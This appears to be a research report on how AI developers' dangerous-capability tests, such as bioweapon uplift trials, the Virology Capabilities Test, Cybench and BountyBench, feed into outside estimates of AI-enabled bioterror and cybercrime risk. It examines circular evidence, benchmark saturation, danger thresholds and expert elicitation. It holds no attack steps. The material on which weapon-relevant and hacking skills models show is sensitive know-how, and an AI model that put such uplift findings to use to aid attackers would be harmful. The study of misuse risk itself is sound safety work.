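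Reviewers also introduce errors that have nothing to do with developers' motives. The mid-2026 reviewer writes that no group completed all the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The trial's paper reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI did so, as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The conclusion that AI made no significant difference still holds, but an analyst who relied on the review could wrongly set the baseline chance of success at zero. The error is easy to fix because the paper gives the counts.

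The correct figure can be harder to identify in a developer's document. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the 2.53-fold gain in a column headed Claude Opus 4.6, with a note in the same cell that the result is for Opus 4. The company had not repeated the trial for the newer model. Anyone who copied the number without the note would attribute it to the wrong model.

### Looking for a closed loop

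Anthropic is not known to have supported any of its trial results with an outside estimate based on that same result.

The closest case to circular evidence is in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The company wrote that preliminary analysis suggests AI could materially increase the likelihood of chemical and biological attacks, and its footnote cites only Righetti's paper. This would be circular if Righetti's figures relied on Anthropic's tests, but the one developer result that bears on his main inputs came from OpenAI. Anthropic also cited the paper for the general danger, not as evidence about Claude. The dependence is therefore between companies, since an OpenAI result had a small influence on an outside estimate that Anthropic later cited.

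A developer could reuse its own results through an outside forecast without outsiders knowing. Anthropic said in the Opus 4.5 card that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model, and in the Opus 4.6 card it cited "quantitative risk modeling" as part of its case that Opus 4.6 stayed below a danger threshold. It didn't publish the inputs to this modeling in either card. If some of them came from an outside forecast that relied on Claude's test results, Anthropic would be using its own evidence twice. There is no sign that this happened, but only Anthropic can rule it out.

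Outsiders also reuse developers' reasons for choosing a test. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks AI progress on dangerous skills, explains that it chose the Virology Capabilities Test because major developers share it, and quotes the Opus 4.5 card as support. If Anthropic cited TakeoverBench as proof that the test had become a standard, the argument would be circular.

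### When a developer reports bad news

Developers can fairly argue that they hold the best evidence, since they have the fullest access to their own models. Participants in RAND's trial, for example, used public versions that refused some of their requests. Excluding developers' trials would leave an analyst with less evidence, much of it worse. It is better to include each trial but count it only once, however many reviews repeat its results.

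The companies also point out that they publish findings against their own interest. How far this should reassure a reader depends on whether they would have published the same thing if it were false:

weight of a statement = chance of publishing it if true ÷ chance of publishing it if false

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an embarrassing lapse that Anthropic disclosed itself. A company has almost no reason to invent such a lapse. If, for illustration, the chance of the company making this statement were 30% if the lapse occurred and 1% if it didn't, the statement would get a weight of 30 and be strong evidence that the lapse occurred.

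A report that a model is dangerously capable is different because it also advertises the model. Zvi notes that safety tests at the frontier are often credible indications of capability too. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* has a table of benchmark scores above a warning that models of this class could help people create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. The trade publication Forkast calls Anthropic's safety positioning an "investor narrative". That opinion identifies a real benefit to the company, but it isn't evidence of exaggeration. If a company would publish a danger finding 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the weight of a published finding falls to 3, the ratio of the two rates.

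How much an admission burdens a company also depends on what the company must do afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. At the time, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since changed the wording to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic had signalled the change in the Mythos Preview card, arguing that a literal reading of the threshold would already cover many models. Even so, the admission burdened Anthropic less than it would have if it had triggered the safeguards for that threshold.

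Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is more persuasive because the company accepted a burden. Participants in the planning trial scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below Anthropic's mark of 2.8, but the company applied stricter safeguards anyway and called them a precaution. Its willingness to accept that burden is good evidence that it was unsure about the danger. The trial's result is still imprecise. Anthropic gave the participants' score as 63%, plus or minus 13 points, so even if the control group's 25% is taken as exact, they could have scored anywhere from 2 to 3 times as high.

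## Tests and danger thresholds shared with developers

An analyst who doubts a score in a system card can rerun the test. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio ran its own tests of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI gave it a week's access to two unreleased versions and turned off the filter that blocks biological content. The later version scored 52.0% (±0.3 points) on the Virology Capabilities Test.

A second run can show that a developer copied a number wrongly, reported only its best attempt or set up the test badly. It can't show whether the test measures the danger, because both runs use the same questions. Two examiners who mark the same written driving test and agree have confirmed the mark, but the candidate may still be unable to park. A score has three parts:

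score = real ability at the dangerous task + mismatch between test and task + error in running or reporting the test

Averaging several runs reduces the running error, which differs from run to run, but not the mismatch, which stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the running error is typically 3 points and the mismatch 20. If they are unrelated, their combined size is the square root of 3² + 20², or about 20.2 points. Averaging ten independent runs reduces that only to 20.0. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points comes from repeating the same questions at least ten times, so it doesn't measure the mismatch.

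Running error can also be large, because models refuse some questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with especially worrying viruses. It scores far below GPT-5.5 if refusals count as wrong answers, but above it if only the few questions it answered are counted.

### Tests developers built and tests they adopted

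Developers wrote some of the tests they report. Anthropic's planning trial is one, and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini includes results from an unpublished test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. Ho and Berg point out that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model would do on another company's private test. Anyone who uses such a result depends on the developer for the questions, the marking and the score.

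Outsiders built many of the other tests. By Ho and Berg's count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench from the research organisation FutureHouse, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice quiz on hazardous knowledge. xAI had apparently published no biological tests by mid-2025, but its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* now lists all three.

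When outsiders write a test, the developer can't tailor the questions to its own model. But if developers adopt the test and outsiders derive risk estimates from it, any flaw in the questions affects both the developers' results and the outside estimates. Developers can also influence which test outsiders choose without writing any of it, as with TakeoverBench's choice of the virology test. SaferAI likewise justified its choice of one cyber benchmark by noting that it was widely used and appeared in Anthropic's system cards.

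### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio concentrated on methods useful both in ordinary virology and for misuse, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

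Virologists set the expert baseline by answering questions from their own sub-fields that they had neither written nor reviewed. They could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had been given, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

The experts' average was low partly because of how the team designed the test. The team wanted questions that a web search would not answer, and SecureBio's multiple-response format requires test-takers to select every correct option. A virologist who spots the main fault in an experiment but misses a lesser one gets no credit. So although o3 scored about twice the experts' average, this does not mean that it is twice as good at fixing experiments.

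The 52.0% for GPT-5.5 was the highest score SecureBio had measured by April 2026, and it beat every expert who took the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. Anthropic and xAI also report scores on the test. Later models may have done better, but scores from different documents are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, places Beam among the best models, but it used only the questions without images. By the report's count, this excluded 172 of 279 questions and left 107, on which experts averaged 21.1%. A Beam score would therefore come from a quite different set of questions than GPT-5.5's 52.0%.

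Beam's developer also cautions that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Ho and Berg consider the test the most informative of the three common biology benchmarks. They think a poor score would be good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of what making a weapon involves.

Outsiders have drawn very different conclusions from the same test. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts linked a top score to a fivefold rise in risk. In the AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks, who helped create the test, and Laura Hiscott argue that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reason that a few hundred people from top virology programmes used to have these skills, and language models could give them to hundreds of millions. They treat a high score as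 nearly the same as a virologist's ability, but whether it is remains in doubt.

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the virology test as "the leading reference point for AI-bio risk discussions". Other tests can give different results. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions that SecureBio wrote to test very rare expertise, three older OpenAI models refused about 16% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones they answered. An analyst who relied on World Class Bio to judge risk might see no increase in danger from GPT-5.5, even though it set a new record on the virology test.

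### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI applied its six-step method to cybercrime in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from an amateur with up to $1,000 who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit that steals missile designs. The most fully worked example is a ransomware group of about ten people attacking a firm with 75 to 250 employees.

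They first divide the attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. It has 14 broad objectives, which include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and doing the final damage. SaferAI keeps an objective as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. Each stage gets a probability on the assumption that the attacker passed the one before, and the product is the chance that the whole attack succeeds:

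chance of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 after stage 1) × P(stage 3 after stage 2) × …

For its risk indicators, SaferAI looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. It chose two that outsiders had built. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI uses the benchmark's hardest setting, in which the AI has to find the flaw itself.

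For each chosen task, experts estimate the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of passing each stage and the damage, assuming an AI model that can solve that task and all easier ones. Stages that involve cryptography or creative use of tools are matched to Cybench, and stages that involve exploiting live systems are matched to BountyBench. The ransomware model has ten such quantities and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gives 50 estimates. Human experts made the estimates for the ransomware model, and a language model playing the part of experts made them for the other eight risk models.

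In each run of the final simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's ranges. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces some very high totals, which would mostly disappear if the computer mixed answers from different experts.

With the AI of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models and lower in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than the baseline's. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

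### Where the scores came from

To place the AI of late 2025 on these curves, SaferAI needed a score on each benchmark. Cybench's public leaderboard was out of date, with OpenAI's o3-mini on top at 22.5%, so SaferAI took the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic reported 55% on 37 tasks and said infrastructure problems had kept it from running the rest. SaferAI counted the missing tasks as failures, which gave about 20 solved out of the 42 in the current version, or 48%.

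The BountyBench score came from the benchmark's creators, who tested OpenAI's Codex tool running o3. Codex found 5 flaws, with three tries at each. This is an outside measurement, but SaferAI had to adapt it considerably. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI ranked its 47 tasks with help from a language model. The five that Codex solved ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

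Codex had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore describe an AI model with quite different skills, and Murray and colleagues accept that the procedure is imperfect. In the human version of the ransomware model, SaferAI placed Codex at a task that is ranked 13th in the text but 16th in the accompanying table, which is above the cut-off. If the table is right, the rule would have picked a task ranked 3rd, and the estimate for late 2025 is probably too high. An independent score did not prevent either problem, because both arose after the testing.

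SaferAI also used benchmark scores to justify its baseline, which had to come from years when AI gave attackers negligible help. It noted that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But Cybench doesn't test whether a model can write a convincing phishing email. If criminals already benefited from AI in that way, the baseline includes some of that benefit and SaferAI has underestimated AI's uplift.

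Developers report the two benchmarks unevenly. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* has a section on Cybench, as two earlier cards did. xAI tested Grok 4.6 on CyberGym, CVE-Bench, SecureCodeReview and HackerBench instead. Neither company lists BountyBench. An analyst could therefore use Anthropic's figure to place Claude on the Cybench curve, but would have to run the benchmarks on Grok 4.6 to place it.

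### When models reach the top of a benchmark

A benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all of it, after which it can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. SaferAI chose benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, but its curves still end at the hardest tasks on which it asked for estimates, which rank 38th of 42 on Cybench and 47th of 47 on BountyBench. The estimated risk with an AI model that can solve both is well above the estimate for late 2025. A far more capable model would get the same estimate, because the curves include no harder tasks.

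To extend the mapping, SaferAI would have to find harder tasks and question the experts again. Doing this for the ransomware model alone took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. AI models may improve faster than SaferAI can repeat this work. On Cybench, they went from solving 12.5% of the tasks to solving about half in less than a year and a half.

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate has a similar limit because it depends on a single threshold, the performance of the best team of virologists. Once o3 had matched that team, the later rise to 52.0% could not change the 1.5% estimate. Saturation can also produce uninformative agreement. If every new model scores close to 100%, a developer will report no change in capability and an outsider using the same benchmark will report no change in risk, even if the real danger has changed.

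### Whether to multiply or to ask directly

When SaferAI presented its cyber models online, one reader doubted that multiplying so many small estimates was worth the trouble. The reader suggested it might be better to describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them how much damage it would do in a year. Experts can allow for some large effects that SaferAI's formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses pushing companies to improve their defences. The reader added that if experts agree on the small questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and using a model the organisers chose hides that disagreement.

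SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they tend to imagine different scenarios when asked about the total. They cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts gave better judgements, though they were unsure that it applied here. They added that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. They conceded that treating the quantities as independent is a limitation. They also said they would like to check the detailed estimates against direct ones, but had lacked the time and money.

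Neither side has tested the two methods against each other on AI-enabled cybercrime, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. The reader's point about missing feedback is serious, since a surge in attacks or a strong defensive response could outweigh many small errors in the individual stages. But asking experts directly for a total would not make the estimate more independent. The detailed description of a new model would probably come from its developer, and nobody could tell afterwards how much it had changed each expert's total. With SaferAI's method, a reader can at least find the 55% from Anthropic's card, replace it and recalculate.

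### Borrowed danger thresholds

Analysts usually apply danger thresholds after finishing an estimate, so the thresholds affect what people conclude from the number but don't change it. OpenAI's safety framework describes severe harm partly in money, on the order of $100 billion, and Righetti compares his result with that level. His estimate is $100 billion a year, or roughly $8 million for each of the 12,000 expected deaths that AI adds in his model.

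OpenAI's $100 billion level describes how bad an outcome would be, while Righetti's figure is a yearly average over many possible years, nearly all of them without an epidemic. At $8 million per death, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost $20 trillion, or 200 times OpenAI's level. An attack that did exactly $100 billion of damage and had a 1% chance of happening each year would add only $1 billion to the average. Righetti took the level from OpenAI, so the match is not evidence that they independently reached the same view of what is intolerable. Laws in California and New York set a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

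In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn the companies' different thresholds into a common minimum that outsiders could check. They start with the companies' own wording and cover cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research, the three categories that the main companies track. The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds they collected.

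| Company and date of policy | What crosses the cyber threshold | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing, since the company dropped the category | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
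| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack | Capability |

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. A model could still cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Two companies could therefore publish opposite verdicts about equally capable models without disagreeing on any fact.

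To compare the thresholds, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm that AI adds for each type of attack and then adjust for how the developer releases the model:

added harm under a release condition = exposure factor × (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The exposure factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber values illustrative and say structured expert estimates, incident data and audits should replace them.

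Much of the evidence behind the cyber calculation comes from outsiders. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. But the outside sources overlap. Righetti is a co-author of the $500 billion estimate, and the structure of the calculation comes from SaferAI. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number. They list the missing evidence instead, which is more useful than a precise threshold with little evidence to support it.

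### What common tests compare and what they leave out

Ho and Berg note that benchmarks are the only evaluations whose results outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. If every analyst used a private test instead, nobody could tell whether two estimates differed because of the models or because of the questions. An outsider who reruns a shared test can also catch a developer's mistake, which is much harder with a trial that only the developer can conduct.

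The drawback is that a risk with no test can drop out of both sets of figures. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which attackers trick people instead of breaking into machines, so it had to infer AI's help with it from hacking tasks. Of the nine models, the one for amateur phishing still showed the largest increase from late-2025 AI. SaferAI's simulated experts attributed this to AI's skill at writing personalised emails and researching targets, which neither benchmark measures. Their judgements filled part of the gap, but no test score could confirm them.

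Expert judgement can't fill the gap when nobody has listed the danger. Murray and colleagues say their method does not cover kinds of attack that would exist only because of AI, and they prefer scenarios with a long history. Anterola and colleagues take their three categories from the companies, so a form of misuse that the companies don't track would get no threshold from them or from the companies.

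## Experts who draw on the same sources

Most of the numbers used to convert a test score into a risk estimate come from experts. A virologist who estimates how much a chatbot would help a terrorist has probably never watched anyone try to use one for an attack, so she relies on her own use of AI and on what she has read or heard about it, and some of that comes from developers.

### How an elicitation runs

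Structured elicitation goes back to the Delphi method of the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as panels of experts, lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Organisers usually recruit experts, brief them, collect first estimates, let them compare answers, collect revised estimates and pool the results. Developers' evidence or wording can enter at almost any of these stages.

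What a panel already knows depends largely on who is recruited. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for SaferAI's ransomware model, and nine accepted. People willing to spend weeks on AI and hacking probably follow the subject more closely than those who decline, so they are more likely to have read developers' reports. Organisers can also recruit generalist forecasters, some of whom do as well as specialists on certain tasks. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, it is still unclear whether generalists can judge how much an AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Generalists also start out knowing less about malware or virology, and may rely more on whatever documents are easy to find.

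The briefing defines the question that experts answer. Righetti's hypothetical laboratory trial specified AI models that answer risky questions without refusing, and he gave as an example the research version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had used in its own study. This specification is sensible and contains no test results, but it could lead respondents to picture a developer's experiment. Instructions can also push answers up or down. Righetti warned his reviewers that multiplying estimates for many stages tends to give results that are too low, and asked them to allow for this.

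For the first estimates, SaferAI asks each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value is in that range. The experts also write down their reasons, so readers have some chance of noticing when an estimate came from a system card.

Discussion can spread what one expert has read to the whole panel. If one of nine experts has read a particular card and describes it at the workshop, all nine may use it when they revise. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of a major outbreak fell within a notably narrower range after respondents learned the results of a laboratory trial and saw one another's forecasts. Respondents received both, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

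Pooling experts' estimates adds no evidence, and it can hide disagreement. In survey answers that Righetti examined, respondents split into two camps over whether anyone could identify a virus design capable of starting an epidemic. The median of such a group may be a number that few of them believe. SaferAI weights all experts equally, while some other methods give more weight to those who have performed well. This may improve accuracy, but it doesn't help if the best performers all rely on the same system card.

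### What respondents in the 2025 survey knew

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its 46 specialists from leading molecular biology laboratories, a biological engineering research consortium, biosecurity think tanks and major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. The 22 generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. For each of 13 possible AI capabilities, respondents estimated how the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would change if tests showed that capability in early 2026.

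The specialists put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The generalists gave similar answers. This order is odd, since the influenza condition describes people who can actually make a virus. The gap is small and may be chance, or respondents may have taken a top virology score as a sign that AI would also be good at many other things. Either way, they seem to have found success on a written test about as worrying as a practical ability.

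The same specialists put the risk at 0.4%, rather than 1.25%, if developers stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That judgement depends partly on how well the safeguards work, which developers can test much more thoroughly than outsiders.

The institute's summary does not cover what was in the briefing material or whether respondents saw current test scores. Respondents could not have based the 1.5% on o3's result, because Williams and colleagues obtained that result only after the survey. Respondents may have known how earlier models did on other biology tests, and many had probably heard developers' warnings in general terms.

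Because the forecasters did not know o3's score, their conditional estimate is more independent of OpenAI. But it still depends on their beliefs about what a high virology score means in practice. Two of the people who chose to ask about that score, Jon Sanders and Seth Donoughe, had also helped create the test. They co-wrote both the forecasting study and *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025).

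### Whether people who have read a model can confirm it

Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025. He picked specialists with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended forecasters who had given high-quality answers in its survey. He paid the specialists $1,000 each and the forecasters $400 each, and advised them to spend about five hours on the review. They read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates, then gave a range for each input. An online version of the model calculated the result of their inputs, but their final judgement could differ from it. Afterwards they saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

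The reviewers' median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year with the assumed AI help, fairly close to Righetti's own figures. The six specialists on their own disagreed with him more than this suggests:

| Median estimate | Righetti | Six specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make the virus | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

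The specialists' medians imply that AI triples the risk and adds about 2,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a sevenfold rise and 12,000 added deaths in Righetti's estimate. Subtracting medians gives a rough result, especially with six people, but the specialists and Righetti seem to differ widely on how much of the risk AI would cause, even though they agree on its general size.

The reviewers read the draft critically. One objected that Righetti had left out people over 65, and another asked why an attacker couldn't take out a loan. For some inputs, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. A review like this is a good way to find mistakes and missing considerations.

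Expert review of a draft is a weak way to confirm its numbers, because reviewers may start from the author's figure and adjust too little. Suppose a reviewer would have estimated 0.01% independently, but sees 0.15% in the draft and gives the two figures equal weight. The reviewer's estimate would then be their geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 0.15, or about 0.04%. The gap between author and reviewer would shrink from fifteenfold to about fourfold, although the reviewer has no new evidence about epidemics. Righetti acknowledges this problem and describes it as a trade-off between giving people detailed information and anchoring them to it.

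He also told the reviewers that he would update the report in response to their feedback. The published comparison uses his final figures, so some of the agreement may have come from him moving his figures towards theirs. The five forecasters had also already answered a survey that he used as one source for his estimate that 1% of science graduates could make the virus. If they accepted that estimate in the review, they were partly agreeing with their own earlier answers.

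Righetti had reviewers give ten-minute "flash" estimates of how many people could engineer a virus and how likely an attack was before they read the main evidence. Comparing these with their final answers would show how far the draft anchored them, but his main results include only the final answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is a better check on the baseline, since its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. Their median was 0.3%, and he writes that he did not know of it when he arrived at 0.15%. He suggests that their figure is higher partly because it includes laboratory accidents. But he used the same respondents' answers about laboratory success, so the two figures are only partly independent.

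### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's nine human experts received a baseline value for each quantity but no finished estimate. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who were far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as they might if they had noticed the disagreement. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. The human panel is therefore a rough standard for judging any substitute.

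SaferAI used language models to produce estimates because its nine risk models needed thousands of them and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime. For each estimate, SaferAI gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the baseline value and a description of one of five imaginary experts. It instructed Claude to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, give a first estimate and range, check what the range implied, and settle on a final answer. In early trials, a second round in which the simulated experts saw the combined estimates made little difference, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

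For the ransomware model, SaferAI could compare Claude's estimates with the human panel's. Claude's estimates of the chance of passing each stage of the attack were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. Errors like that compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if two were each 70% lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the human figure. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's.

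The close match on probabilities partly reflects how little room the humans and Claude had to disagree. Both started from the same baseline values, and a probability can't exceed 100%. If the baseline chance of passing a stage is 75%, any two estimators who think AI helps must answer between 75% and 100%, whatever they know about hacking.

Claude's answers also varied less than the humans' did, and some were inconsistent with each other. The prompts explained that an AI model able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too, yet Claude sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been responding to how relevant each task was to the attack, or judging difficulty more accurately than they had when ranking the tasks. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them stay consistent.

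The five simulated experts all come from one model, so a false claim that Claude learned in training can appear in all five sets of answers, a dependence that a human panel does not have. Claude's training text probably included system cards and news reports about them, and Anthropic then trained it further. Nobody outside the company can trace a particular estimate back through that training. Using another developer's model would remove Anthropic's influence on the training but not the public text that both models probably learned from.

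In eight of the nine risk models, Claude produced the estimates that link capability to risk. The Cybench score that helped place the AI of late 2025 on the capability scale came from Anthropic's report on the same Claude model. The estimates and the score therefore both depend on one company, though the reasoning isn't circular, because the score does not rest on the estimates.

Claude's estimates of the risk were lower than the humans', and Murray and colleagues warn that the eight models that rely on Claude may understate the risk. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that there was too little evidence that simulated experts work, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether they do.

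### The same people in several studies

Some of the same people appear in the author lists and acknowledgements of different biological studies. The table lists them, along with two specialists who advised Righetti and also reviewed his model.

| Person | Forecasting study (Williams and colleagues) | Virology test (Götting and colleagues) | Bioterrorism model (Righetti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Righetti | Author | No listed role | Author |
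| Bridget Williams | Lead author | No listed role | Helped run the review |
| Seth Donoughe | Author | Author | Thanked for discussions |
| Jon Sanders | Author | Author | No listed role |
| James Black and Ezra Karger | Authors | No listed role | Thanked for discussions |
| Five forecasters | Respondents | No listed role | Reviewers |
| Gary Ackerman and Rocco Casagrande | No listed role | No listed role | Thanked for discussions; reviewers |

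Some reviewers' employers also connect the studies to developers. Righetti lists Casagrande as a managing director at Deloitte, the firm that designed Anthropic's virus protocol trial for Opus 4.5. Another reviewer, Jon Laurent, worked at FutureHouse, which built the LAB-Bench test that several developers use. A third, Forest Crawford, worked at RAND. The lists can't show every such connection, because Righetti's acknowledgements name more than 30 people without their employers.

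A largely separate group produced the cybercrime estimates. SaferAI's report on its nine risk models shares no authors with the forecasting study or the virology test, and none of its 20 authors lists a developer as an employer. If biosecurity specialists are wrong about novices in laboratories, their error is unlikely to reach SaferAI's figures through the report's authors.

Few people understand both virology and AI, and anyone planning a serious study would want to consult them, so Donoughe's part in all three projects is no reason to think that he biased any result. It does make the projects dependent on his judgement. If he were wrong about how well answers to written questions predict laboratory skill, the same mistake could affect the test, the survey that uses it as a condition, and the advice he gave Righetti. Treating the three projects as separate confirmations would therefore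 count his judgement more than once.

### Whether experts absorb developers' framing

A more speculative concern is that experts adopt developers' way of describing the danger as well as their test results. OpenAI, for example, has warned that its models are close to helping novices create known biological threats. Righetti's main scenario similarly involves individuals making known viruses with help from AI. He may have borrowed the idea, but the similarity alone doesn't show that he did.

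But he gives his own reason for the choice. A skilled group may already have a good chance of success, so AI has less to add, whereas a novice starts from almost nothing. Anyone measuring the risk that AI adds might choose the same focus without reading OpenAI's warning. Ideas can also pass from outsiders to developers. The creators of the virology test tentatively suggested that expert-level help with troubleshooting dangerous methods should itself count as a technology open to misuse, and developers later adopted their test.

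The survey forecasts are some evidence that specialists did not adopt AI developers' views wholesale. If they had shared an AI company's expectation of rapid progress, they probably would not have predicted that models would take until after 2030 to match the top virologists. They could still have absorbed developers' ideas about what would happen once models reached that level, which is a separate question.

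The documents show that some people worked on several of the studies, that Righetti's reviewers read his estimates before giving their own, and that one panel's estimates converged after its members shared information, but not that any expert's estimate would have been different without developers' wording. Righetti gave all his reviewers the draft, and SaferAI gave its whole panel the same baseline values, so neither study has a comparison group.

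An experiment could test how developers' evidence affects specialists' risk estimates by randomly assigning the specialists to three groups. All three would read the same background on past attacks and laboratory work. The first group would read nothing else, the second would also read developers' test results in neutral wording, and the third would read the same results in the developers' own words. A difference between the first two groups would show the effect of the results, and a difference between the second and third would show the effect of the framing. The organisers would have to collect the estimates before any discussion, or the groups would influence one another.

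The best question to ask is conditional, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI raised novices' laboratory success by 10 percentage points. System cards mostly describe what current models can do, and the question already specifies AI's effect. If a developer's wording still changed the answers, that would be fairly clear evidence of a framing effect.

Such an experiment could easily be too small. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups is

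people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of answers ÷ size of effect)²

In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of respondents' estimates of the yearly risk of a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. On a scale where each unit is a factor of ten, the standard deviation is about 1.7 if the answers are roughly bell-shaped, and doubling an estimate adds 0.3. The rule then gives about 500 people per group, far more than any of these panels had.

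Asking each person for an estimate before and after the reading would greatly reduce the number of people needed, because only the change in each person's estimate would matter. If the changes had a standard deviation of 0.4, about 28 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling, and about 83 to detect a 1.5-fold shift. Three groups of 28 would total 84 people, only slightly more than the 77 whom Parry and colleagues surveyed.

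Even a well-run experiment would measure only the effect of what participants read during it. If specialists who have followed AI for years showed no change, the framing might have had no effect on them, or they might have absorbed it long before. The organisers could recruit some virologists and police investigators who have paid little attention to AI, and record what everyone had read beforehand.

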